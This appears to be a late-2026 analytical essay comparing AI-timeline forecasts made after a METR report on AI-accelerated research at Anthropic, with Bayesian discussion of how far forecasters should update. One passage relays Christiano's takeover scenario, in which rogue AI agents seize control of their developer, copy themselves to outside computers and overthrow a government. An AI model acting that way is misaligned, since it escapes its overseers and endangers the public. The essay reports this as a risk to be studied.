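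Patel accepts much of this description of current AI but expects automated research to overcome the problem. His essay of 13 November, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), begins with progress in mathematics. Language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the problem without being able to do either.

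Patel thinks AI research suits such systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, and a long list of proofs only partly helps them do so. AI companies mostly want a method that makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they hardly mind if nobody understands why it works. Persistent trial and error, combined with ideas from neighbouring fields, could therefore achieve a lot. As an example, he cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, two years before its publication in 2017. Many researchers already knew about a technique called attention, one of the transformer's main ingredients.

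AI research differs from mathematics in two ways that weaken the comparison. A computer can check a proof with little compute, whereas testing a training method uses the experiment compute that is already scarce. Some methods also show their full value only at large scale, and Forethought's podcast lists the transformer among these breakthroughs. Automated researchers running thousands of small experiments might have dismissed it.

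Patel answered other objections on 24 November in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Cindy Wu had objected that AI can only improve on a measure that somebody has defined, and that most of the difficulty in building general AI is defining measures that AI cannot game. Patel proposed several measures that do not depend on any particular design. Developers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game. They could also train an AI only on texts written before 1700 and see how quickly it works out general relativity.

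The video game is the most relevant of these to the step from SAR to TED-AI because it tests how fast an AI learns something new. People learn unfamiliar games far faster than current AI does. But games give quick, clear feedback, so an AI could become excellent at learning them and remain poor at work where success is a matter of judgment.

Patel also argues that narrow skill at AI research leads to general improvement in AI. He says GPT-6 is still narrow, since it can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot replace his video editor, yet it is far better than GPT-3 at almost everything. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between those two models, resulting in AI that is as generally capable as people and improving quickly. However, the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 also came from much larger training runs. Repeating it in a year with roughly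 the same chips would require better software to supply the gains that previously came from more computing power, and Erdil doubts that it can.

### Whether better learning can replace missing data

Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, spent tens of thousands of dollars or more on computing power to compare public training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated better synthetic text. That work takes expertise in machine learning rather than in law or medicine, so a SAR could presumably do it too.

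The study covers pretraining, but AI companies increasingly pay specialists for other kinds of data. Davidson's September article cites reports that OpenAI has paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. He also distinguishes data that captures existing human skill from data that goes beyond it. Filtering can remove bad examples and leave the best human ones, but an AI already as good as top experts needs better examples than anyone has produced. It would have to create them itself, by thinking for longer or by designing problems whose answers it can check. Davidson expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not to stop it accelerating. If every step takes 50% longer, for example, each can still take less time than the one before.

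His article describes another obstacle, which he calls a paradigm tax. Current AI understands transformers partly because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about them. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist. An AI could match human researchers at today's methods, then fall behind them at the methods it has just invented. It could write its own training material, but this takes time and computing power. Davidson would be surprised if the data problems within AI research made an explosion take more than twice as long.

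Davidson argues that better learning algorithms would give AI skills outside AI research. The algorithm behind AlphaZero can learn either chess or Go, even though a neural network trained on chess is bad at Go. The transformer was developed for language but also works for images, sound and robot control. If automated researchers develop an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does, Davidson argues, it will probably work in most professions. People show that such learning is possible. In a similar reply to Erdil, Kokotajlo says he expects limits such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly" as progress accelerates.

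Kokotajlo's answer depends on the acceleration that Erdil questions. A software-only loop that produces years' worth of progress might well yield an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person. If the loop stops early, AI will still need vast amounts of data in each field, and collecting it will take as long as Tadepalli's sceptics expect. METR's report affects this part of the dispute only indirectly, by making a strong first stage of the loop seem more likely. It contains no evidence on how quickly AI's ability to learn from few examples is improving.

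An AI that learns efficiently also needs data to learn from. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job. This fits reasonably well with the definition of TED-AI, which allows three months of preparation. But some of the most valuable skills involve rare decisions whose results take years to appear, so four months of recordings would contain few complete examples. Companies may also refuse to share their data because it protects them from competitors. Davidson thinks AI companies could offer to train an AI that only the data's owner may use, and that competition would eventually push reluctant companies to accept.

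He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. Even on this favourable estimate, if a SAR arrived in the middle of 2027, AI might not do most jobs until 2028.

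## Who changed their forecast, and by how much

Most forecasters who revised their timelines in November did so within two weeks of METR's report, but they did not all forecast the same milestone. The AI Futures Project gave dates for automated AI research. On 16 November, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a probability for superintelligence in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*. A day later, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that "monumentally transformative things" might be months rather than years away.

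The table covers individuals and one group, but not forecasting sites or prediction markets. "None given" means that the forecaster did not compare the new view with an earlier figure for the same milestone.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Earlier forecast | New forecast | Conditions | What the forecaster credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 10 November | SAR and TED-AI | SAR: 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo), later for Lifland and Halstead | SAR: medians from May to November 2027. TED-AI: 35% to 65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Mainly METR's report |
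| Ajeya Cotra, 6 November | Superintelligence | None given | Within a year, as a "naive" extrapolation | The acceleration compounds | METR's report |
| Paul Christiano, 16 November | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | None given | One in three within a year | No slowdown | The current course of AI development |
| Dwarkesh Patel, 13 and 24 November | Superintelligence | None given | By 2030 | None stated | AI's success in mathematics, which he expects AI research to repeat |
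| Zvi Mowshowitz, 18 November | SAR | None given | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Later if companies or governments slow down | Company statements and existing trends, which METR's report matched |
| Olle Häggström, 17 November | "Monumentally transformative things" | Longer, no figure | Possibly months rather than years | None stated | Recent events, then Christiano's interview |
| Tom Davidson, 18 November | Full automation of AI research | Longer, no date | Much sooner, no date | METR's report is right | METR's report |
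| Ege Erdil, 27 November | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion; full automation | None given | About 20% before 2029; median 2040 for full automation | None stated | Doubts that software alone can sustain an explosion |
| Karthik Tadepalli, 22 November | Superintelligence | Accepted METR's findings, no date | Not likely in 2027, no probability | None stated | Experiment compute, OpenAI's survey and Google DeepMind's recovery |

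The AI Futures Project is the only entry with old and new figures for the same milestone, so only its change can be measured. In August, Kokotajlo thought SAR was as likely as not to arrive by the end of 2028, about 28 months away. In November, the group's medians were six to twelve months away. The wait was 16 to 22 months shorter, and three of those months were the time that had passed between the forecasts.

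His colleagues changed their forecasts at least as much. In August, Lifland's date for automated coding was January 2030, so his median for SAR was no earlier than that. By November, his SAR median was no later than November 2027, at least 26 months sooner. The same reasoning gives a change of at least 14 months for Halstead. Lifland, the most cautious of the three in August, made the largest revision, and the group's forecasts are now much closer together.

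### Christiano's one in three

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and now runs the Alignment Research Center. He had recently joined OpenAI's board when he spoke to Patel, but he spoke as a private citizen, so his figure is not OpenAI's forecast. As a board member, he may see more of the company's internal progress than outsiders do.

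Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about one in three, provided that developers do not slow down. He defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with. Patel describes it as powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano's definition is closer to the strict meaning of the word than SAR is, and it may also go beyond TED-AI, but it does not require AI to take over any particular share of the economy. He also argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have the abilities that matter for competing with people. On his view, AI might become dangerous to governments well before it has collected enough data to do most people's jobs.

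He separately said that the risk of AIs taking over or disempowering humanity in the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. If only a superintelligence could take over, and full-speed development has a one in three chance of producing one, then a takeover risk above 10% means he gives such a superintelligence more than a 30% chance of taking over within the year. That is consistent with his view that no single current approach to controlling superintelligence has better than even odds of working.

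In Christiano's scenario, as Häggström summarises it, a swarm of rogue AI agents gains effective control of the company that built them and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies of superhuman AI then take control of the infrastructure that depends on the internet, and finally overthrow the US government. Christiano stressed that the timing was highly uncertain but considered it plausible that all of this could happen within six to twelve months.

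He therefore wants the leading companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their research secrets and their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Without better security, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and the companies would then find it hard to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. He also doubts that their risk assessments are mature enough for them to notice in time.

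Christiano's proposed pause on algorithmic progress would be more targeted than a halt to all AI development. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so algorithmic progress presumably caused much of the recent speed-up. Lifland and colleagues, who want a broader pause, also warn about theft.

Christiano's one-in-three forecast assumes that nobody acts on either call for a pause. Someone who agrees with him but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown large enough to prevent superintelligence within the year would put the overall probability at about 23%. If the companies pause and superintelligence doesn't appear by November 2027, that won't make his forecast wrong.

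Christiano's one in three chance of superintelligence by November 2027 doesn't cover the following year. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by then, and the chance for the next twelve months is again one in three, the total chance by November 2028 is 56% (1 − 2/3 × 2/3). If the chance in the second year is only half as large, perhaps because the absence of an explosion suggests some obstacle, the total is 44%. Christiano gave neither figure, but a one in three chance within a year is compatible with a median in 2028 or much later.

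He clearly expects the danger sooner than he did, but there are no before-and-after figures to show how far his forecast moved. He told Patel that the danger had gone from a hypothetical risk at some point in the future to a severe one over the next six to twelve months, and that it had been on his mind especially in recent weeks. His predictions are among the prominent reactions to METR's report that Mowshowitz lists.

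### Patel, Mowshowitz and the forecasters without dates

Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, which is a notable change of emphasis for him. On 24 November he said that for a year and a half he had been one of the main people arguing that models lack basic learning abilities, and that this limits their productivity. He still holds that view, and thinks it "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it could automate all white-collar work. His forecast depends on automated researchers supplying what current AI lacks, so someone could agree with him about GPT-6 and still reject his date.

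Patel's forecast of superintelligence "by 2030" also does not rule out a substantial chance of it in 2027, though he gives no figure for that year. If "by 2030" means even odds by the end of 2029, and the chance is the same every month until then, the probability by the end of 2027 is about 22%. A forecaster who thinks several slow steps have to come first would give a lower probability.

Mowshowitz changed his mind less than most because METR's estimate matched what he already believed about OpenAI and Anthropic. On 9 November, he wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He added that this could be wrong if the estimates were mistaken, AI research hit a bottleneck, the results had less impact than people expect, or somebody stopped the companies. Nine days later he put a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, so he did not adopt the extrapolation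 as his own forecast.

His two statements about SAR roughly fix his median. "Somewhat under 50%" by the end of 2027 could mean 40%. Being surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR exists at the end of 2028 could mean he gives that a 20% chance. If the probability grows steadily during 2028, his median falls in the spring of that year. It might be some months later, because a system merely close to a SAR would not quite count. On these assumptions, his median is less than a year later than those of the AI Futures Project.

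Mowshowitz is more cautious about what follows in 2027. He thinks it is a clear mistake to see no real chance of superintelligence that year, but he worries that others now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He considers it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity could lose control of its future during the year, which sounds similar to Christiano's 10%.

Mowshowitz also warns that people use "timeline" for at least six different things. It can mean the time until an AI has certain abilities, until it affects the physical world, until AI has taken over AI research, until human decisions no longer make a practical difference, until AIs are visibly in charge, or until everyone is dead. Christiano's one in three is for an AI having certain abilities, whereas his 10% is for an actual takeover. Newspapers that quote either number as "the chance of superintelligence taking over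 next year" would be mixing the two.

Häggström's forecast is harder to place on any of these scales. The week before Christiano's interview, he first said that his timelines were shortening, and he said that the interview added "further fuel". He attaches no probability to "months rather than years", and "may well happen" could mean anything from perhaps 20% to more than 50%. His forecast also isn't independent of Christiano's, because he gives weight to Christiano's experience and reputation, so treating the two as separate evidence for short timelines counts part of the same judgment twice.

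Davidson now expects automated AI research much sooner than he did, but he gives no date for it. On 12 November, he wrote that the reason was that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. By 18 November, he was saying only that, if METR's report is right, AI is already speeding up research more than he had expected. The later claim is easier to defend because METR measured the pace of progress, not AI's skill as a researcher.

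Cotra's extrapolation is conditional, so it does not amount to a forecast that superintelligence is more likely than not by November 2027. However, she had already learned that her cautious predictions could fail quickly. In January 2026, when the best model's time horizon at a 50% success rate was about five hours, she predicted that the best would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software engineering forecasts much too conservative.

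She had expected growth from five hours to 24 in a year, which takes about 2.3 doublings. Going from five to 12 takes about 1.3, so more than half of that growth seemed to have happened already. But METR's confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true improvement could have been almost nothing or more than she had predicted for the whole year. The measurement gave her good reason to move her forecast earlier, but it was poor evidence of how far to move it.

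Greenblatt also based his caution on recent observations. He had seen reasonably good arguments that progress in 2025 could be very fast, which might have meant AI completing eight-hour tasks by that summer. In August, his *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer run, so recent progress was around 50% faster than the historical pace. Much larger training runs had not produced any very large jump.

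By his reasoning from April 2026, METR's report could change his forecast a lot if he accepted a large labour uplift. An uplift of 4 would put his median for an Automated Coder about 1.3 years away, which is early 2028 if counted from November 2026. An uplift of 2 would change his forecast much less. These estimates apply his April rule to later evidence, whereas his own November forecast would also take into account whatever else he learned in the seven months between.

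### Erdil and Tadepalli

Patel expected Erdil and Kokotajlo to disagree more than they did in their recorded debate. They differed mainly on the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, which Erdil put at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. They agreed that this gap was not huge, and that even a 20% chance was high enough to require a serious plan.

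Erdil's 20% is odds of one to four, so he would move to 50% if he saw evidence that was four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. METR's report probably isn't such evidence for him, since it gives little information about how long the feedback loop would run. A longer period of accelerating progress on a nearly fixed number of chips would be more relevant, but no company has yet reported one.

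Erdil gives a one in five chance of superhuman experts within about two years and a median of 2040 for full automation. These forecasts are consistent if the near future is unusually uncertain. Spread evenly over the period before 2029, the 20% is about 10% a year. If full automation followed immediately in all those cases, the remaining chance would have to average only about 4% a year to reach even odds by the middle of 2040. If full automation never came before 2029, the later average would be about 6%. In both cases, the chance per year is higher now than in the 2030s.

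One would expect this shape from a forecaster who thinks the explosion will either come soon or not come from software alone. If it hasn't come by 2029, further progress depends on slower work, such as building more chips and collecting data. His median of 2040 is therefore a poor guide to how worried he is about 2027 and 2028, and a newspaper that reported only that number would make him sound far more relaxed than he is.

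Both men also made predictions for 2027 that outsiders can check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Even Erdil's predictions would be impressive progress, though beating a game after long practice is easier than learning it as quickly as a person does, which Patel treats as a sign of general intelligence. Whether superintelligence exists at the end of 2027 will be stronger evidence about Kokotajlo's forecast than about Erdil's, because Erdil's 20% forecast covers another year and allows for either result.

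Tadepalli thinks superintelligence in 2027 is unlikely, but he gives no probability. He presents his view as disagreement with the AI Futures Project, whose range for TED-AI by the end of 2027 he reads as a prediction of superintelligence that year. But the range starts at 35%, and a forecaster who gives 35% also thinks TED-AI probably will not arrive by then. Tadepalli might therefore be close to the most cautious members of the group or very far from them.

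Besides his doubts about the size of the labour uplift, Tadepalli cites Google DeepMind's recovery. He had stopped counting DeepMind among the leaders because he thought stronger internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic in front. The research firm SemiAnalysis had gone further, arguing that staff departures and poor use of computing power meant DeepMind was no longer a frontier company. Six months before Tadepalli's post, the public comparison was between Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 Pro and the much weaker Gemini 3.5 Flash. Then two new Gemini models, Carbon and Neon, did extremely well on benchmarks.

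DeepMind's published results on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's description of Anthropic. He argues that if AI assistance now determined how fast a company progressed, a company with weaker internal AI should have fallen further behind. Instead, it caught up in public models, though he thinks it probably still trails on internal ones.

DeepMind's results are reasonable evidence against the idea that one company will use recursive self-improvement to pull permanently ahead. They are weaker evidence about how fast the most advanced AI is improving, because a company that starts behind can copy published methods, hire people who know the unpublished ones and concentrate on known weaknesses, none of which helps the leader. The results would be stronger evidence against METR's estimate if DeepMind had moved well past Anthropic with little help from AI.

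### Headlines and outside opinion

By the third week of November, the revisions had reached the general press. On 19 November, the defence news site Defense One published *‘I was seriously wrong’* by Croxton (2026). According to the headline, experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. The government technology site Nextgov also published the article. The headline does not name the person who admitted the error, and by then it could have described several forecasters. Cotra had written in March that her predictions were too conservative, and the AI Futures Project was publicly looking for the mistake in its model.

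The rest of the headline is accurate but fits very different views. "May arrive as soon as next year" is consistent with Christiano's one-in-three estimate. It is also consistent with Erdil's forecast, which allows some chance of superhuman experts before 2029 but puts full automation around 2040. The headline would have needed a probability to distinguish the two. Readers who take it to mean that experts expect superintelligence in 2027 would be wrong about most of them.

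Headlines had given the opposite impression at the start of the year. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that Kokotajlo now thought superintelligence might emerge closer to 2034. The AI Futures Project had objected that similar reports misread its forecasts. A reader of the two headlines would think that expert opinion had moved seven years in ten months.

Kokotajlo actually moved about half as far. In January, his median for TED-AI was December 2030. If he expects superintelligence in 2027, his median for TED-AI is now no later than the end of that year, because the group's definition of superintelligence is stricter. He therefore moved by at least three years. About a year and a half of that came in his April update, seven months before METR's report, so the report can't account for the entire change.

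In The News International's *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026), published on 23 November, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, points to 2027 as a year that could change humanity's future. He cites the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which AI had helped to produce earlier that month, as a sign that a major change has begun. His statement is closer to Patel's argument from mathematics than to the AI Futures Project's argument from METR's report. Wang gave no probability, and his company is spending heavily to build superintelligence.

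Company leaders have a better record on such claims than their incentives might suggest. Two weeks before METR's report, Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). He found that superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts had done better but had still underestimated it, as had Todd himself. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly company leaders, and only by a little. Things they had expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

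Wang's forecast of the end of 2027 implies a wait of about 13 months. Todd's rule would extend that to as much as 39 months, or early 2030, which is close to Patel's date. But Todd derived the rule from short-term claims about products and abilities, and nobody can know yet whether it works for a milestone as far beyond current AI as superintelligence.

Opinion outside this small group was far more conservative before November. Gizmodo reported on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveyed computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and AI researchers about the future of AI. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, helped lead the panel. Its members expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies were promising. They answered before METR's report, so their answers don't reflect any reaction to it, and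 Todd's comparison gives some reason to think that they underestimated the pace of progress. Their answers do show that the forecasters in the table are not a representative sample of experts. People who publish AI timelines tend to already think that transformative AI could come soon.

Some sceptics base their doubts on ordinary work. After Patel published his essay on recursive self-improvement, a reader called Jim asked him whether he had a real job in which he used AI every day. Jim wrote that he did, and that "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel replied that he also used AI every day, and he partly agreed about its limits. Jim's objection fairly challenges anyone who thinks current AI can already replace office workers. It is less effective against METR's finding, which concerns only Anthropic. The company's staff build the models, know how to use them and work on problems with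 unusually clear measures of success, so Anthropic could be moving twice as fast even if Jim notices little difference in his own job.

### Even odds of superintelligence in 2027

All the members of the AI Futures Project now think AI research is more likely than not to be automated in 2027. For superintelligence itself, Christiano gives a one in three chance within a year, Patel expects it by 2030, and Tadepalli thinks 2027 is unlikely. Erdil gives about a 20% chance to a less demanding milestone over a longer period. Mowshowitz puts SAR below even odds, so he must put anything that has to come after it lower still. Häggström and Davidson have not given probabilities, and Cotra has given an extrapolation rather than a probability.

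According to Patel's summary of the debate, only Kokotajlo clearly expects superintelligence in the strict sense in 2027. Some of his colleagues may put the chance of TED-AI by the end of that year at 50% or higher, since the group's estimates go up to 65%, but at least one puts it well below 50%.

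## Whether forecasters moved too far, or too late

Mowshowitz thinks many of the forecasters who shortened their timelines in November should have done so months earlier, whereas Tadepalli thinks they shortened them too quickly. Judging either complaint requires a way to work out how far METR's report should have moved a forecast.

### How far new evidence should move a forecast

The answer depends on how much likelier METR's findings are if AI is progressing fast than if it isn't. For a forecast of SAR in 2027, Bayes' rule says

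new odds = old odds × (chance of the findings if SAR comes in 2027 ÷ chance of the findings if it doesn't)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gave SAR in 2027 a 15% chance in October, or odds of 15 to 85. She thinks METR had a 60% chance of finding a doubled pace if SAR was coming in 2027 and a 12% chance if it wasn't. Since 60% is five times 12%, finding a doubled pace multiplies her odds by five, to 75 to 85, which raises her forecast to 47%.

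Most of the argument about what caused the acceleration concerns the 12% estimate. Anthropic could have doubled its pace without being close to SAR if it got the gains from reasoning models late, as nostalgebraist suspects, or if it gave its researchers far more computing power for experiments. METR could also have overestimated the pace. If such explanations made the findings 30% likely in a world without SAR in 2027, rather than 12%, the ratio would be only 2, and the forecast would rise from 15% to 26%.

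The forecast should also move less if it already reflected some of the news. Suppose half of the news was already public, and the public half and the new half each multiply the odds by about 2.2 (the square root of 5). If the forecaster's 15% already reflected the public half, METR's report should take her only to 28%, and going to 47% would be too large a move because it counts the public half twice. If she had ignored the public half, 47% is the right answer, but part of her move came late, because she should already have been at 28% in October.

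Lifland's revision shows roughly what likelihood ratio the real forecasts require. Lifland and colleagues reported that in August he gave automated coding a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. A straight line between those dates gives about 18% by the end of 2027, and the chance he gave SAR by then can't have been higher. His median for SAR now falls within 2027. To move from 18% to 50%, he needs evidence that is 4.6 times as likely if SAR arrives by the end of 2027 as if it doesn't. If his August figure for SAR was 10%, he needs a ratio of 9.

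The report alone is unlikely to explain a ratio of 9, since its own range for the pace goes down to 1.3. Lifland was probably also correcting an August forecast that he had come to think was too late. That would fit the group's conclusion that its model had been wrong, and it is roughly what Mowshowitz accuses forecasters of doing.

### Whether the news was already out

To Mowshowitz, many of the November updates look like "people fixing their failure to update previously". He asks whether anyone needed three people from METR before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their internal pace. In his post of 9 November, he calls a major update in response to the report "probably good and wise", but also a sign of an earlier mistake. He made only minor updates himself.

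Mowshowitz's small change is consistent with Bayes' rule. A result that a forecaster expected can't change her forecast much, because the forecast already allows for it. For example, if she had put the chance of METR finding a doubling at 80% and the chance of SAR in 2027 at 40%, the finding could raise her forecast to 50% at most (0.4 ÷ 0.8). But he gives no earlier probability for SAR, so it is hard to tell how much of his November view he already held in the summer.

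Forecasters had some reason to discount what the companies said. A company about to sell shares has an incentive to describe its progress as fast whether or not SAR is near. If the chance that it does so is 90% when SAR is near and 60% when it isn't (again, invented figures), its statement multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and a 15% forecast rises to 21%. The same report from an outside evaluator that has spent eleven weeks inside the company is much stronger evidence.

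The companies' statements also didn't all support the same conclusion. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, it wrote that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the passage. In interviews, the people involved told Anthropic that they had made the advances without significant help from the weaker models then available. Anthropic said this was its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to support in public.

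A forecaster who trusted Anthropic completely would therefore have concluded in the spring that AI had not caused the jump, and in August that the speed-up was still below 2. The company did not publish a figure of at least 1.5 until September. Mowshowitz's criticism is fair for the six weeks before METR's report, but less fair for the months before that. He is also surprised that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. If people whose job is to test these models missed it, the public evidence was probably less clear than he suggests.

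The AI Futures Project can be criticised more for its confidence than for its dates. In August it said its members felt "somewhat more confident" in their timelines because of better modelling, though the timelines had hardly changed. Three months later they were looking for the error in a model under which METR's finding had less than a 4% chance.

Repeated revisions in one direction would be another sign of late updating, because a forecaster who expects her next revision to shorten her timeline should shorten it now. The AI Futures Project's medians moved later during 2025 and then earlier in April, August and November 2026. The group subtitled its April post "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", which is accurate over the two years. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time, so the 2026 run is only weak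 evidence that the group reacts too slowly.

### Evidence in the other direction

Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". After METR's report came out, he saw people post that the results made them feel physically ill. He thinks they gave full weight to the alarming report but largely disregarded evidence against it, such as Google DeepMind's return to the frontier.

An asymmetric reaction can be reasonable. Strong evidence should move a forecast further than weak evidence, and forecasters can probably learn more about automated research from an eleven-week investigation inside a company than from a rival's benchmark scores. A better test is what the same people would have done if METR had found no doubling. In the example above, the forecaster who goes from 15% to 47% after a doubling must fall to about 7% if METR doesn't find one. If she would fall by less, she could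 expect the report to raise her forecast on average, so she should have raised it before reading. Nobody can run that test now, but forecasters could say before METR's next assessment which results would lengthen their timelines.

DeepMind's recovery should lower the forecast only somewhat, because even in a fast world a company that is behind can catch up by copying the leaders. If the recovery was 0.7 times as likely in a fast world as in a slow one, the invented forecast would drop from 47% to 38%. Even that drop may be too large for a forecast of when any company first reaches SAR, because a third company at the frontier adds another chance of reaching it early.

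METR itself published further contrary evidence on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's tests of public models. The tests included new tasks that would take people far longer than METR's earlier ones, and some that were more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

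In one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is about to join the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

The evaluation-design task matters most for the November forecasts because deciding what is worth testing is a large part of research taste. In the median run of the AI Futures Project's filtered model, AI in September 2026 was already as good as a median human researcher at choosing what to research. That is hard to reconcile with METR's staff finding nothing useful in a set of evaluation designs. The staff may have higher standards than a median researcher, and the tests covered only public models, while Anthropic's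 best models were still internal. Still, the result is evidence about how far AI was from SAR, which METR's investigation at Anthropic did not measure.

If this result is also 0.7 times as likely in a fast world, the invented forecast falls again, to 30%. A forecaster who counted only the report on Anthropic would still be at 47%. But a fair tally also has to include evidence for fast progress from outside METR, such as AI's results in mathematics, which persuaded Patel. And the AI Futures Project can hardly be blamed for leaving out tests that METR published ten days after the group's update. How the group uses them in its next update will be a better check on Tadepalli's complaint.

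### Relying on evidence that outsiders cannot see

All these ratios depend on how far a reader trusts METR, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers have good reason to trust METR, which took no money for the work and contradicted Anthropic in its reviews of the company's February and August reports. Its staff had also expected little acceleration and had to change their minds, so they are less likely to have simply found what they were looking for.

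METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR says the table and other descriptions in the text cover every redaction that mattered for its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are.

But they still can't check how METR weighed the evidence, and the redactions may make the published argument one-sided. Anthropic wanted to keep details such as new training methods from other developers, whereas the general claim that Claude speeds up research reveals little. Anthropic was therefore more likely to redact explanations that don't involve AI, and it did redact one from a researcher. METR saw the unredacted evidence and still put AI's share at about 80%, so the redactions need not have biased its own judgment, but they make it harder for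 outsiders to argue for a lower share.

Even modest doubt about the source weakens the evidence a lot. Suppose there is a one in five chance that METR would have reported a doubling whether or not SAR was near, perhaps because Anthropic's internal figures are misleading. The findings would then be 68% likely in a fast world and about 30% likely in a slow one. The ratio falls from 5 to 2.3, so the forecast rises from 15% to 29% instead of 47%. A reader can think METR is honest and competent and still make this adjustment.

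Someone with subpoena power could see more. Mowshowitz suggests Congress should want to read the full report, and he endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that it subpoena Anthropic. A second group of evaluators with the same access as METR would also help, particularly if it worked without first seeing METR's conclusions.

Treating each prominent person who shortened their timelines in November as separate evidence makes the case for shorter timelines look stronger than it is, because it counts the same METR report several times. If five forecasters each had independent evidence that multiplied the odds by 5, their combined evidence would multiply the odds by 3,125 and raise a 15% forecast above 99%. If their only evidence were the same METR report, it would multiply the odds by 5 only once and raise the forecast to 47%.

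The real forecasters fall in between, but many nearly share a single source. The AI Futures Project, Cotra and Davidson all reason mainly from METR's findings. Häggström gives weight to Christiano, and Kokotajlo and Lifland partly rely on Greenblatt's estimates. Patel's argument from mathematics is more independent, and Christiano's forecast may be too, because he sits on OpenAI's board.

Many of these people also held similar views already. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes how many people in AI safety and the neighbouring rationalist and effective altruist communities have come to expect that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that the world will change radically soon after. Williams refuses to dismiss these beliefs, partly because some people who take them seriously have impressive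 forecasting records. But he points out that each belief combines a claim about direction with one about speed and scale. A community can be right about the direction of AI for years, and earn a good reputation for it, while its members share the same error about timing.

### What past forecasts show

Past forecasts give some idea of which way such errors usually go. In October, Todd scored past forecasts, including some he had made in August 2025 as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

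| What people forecast | Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
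| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion, at Anthropic |
| AI solving a major open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024 | About 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

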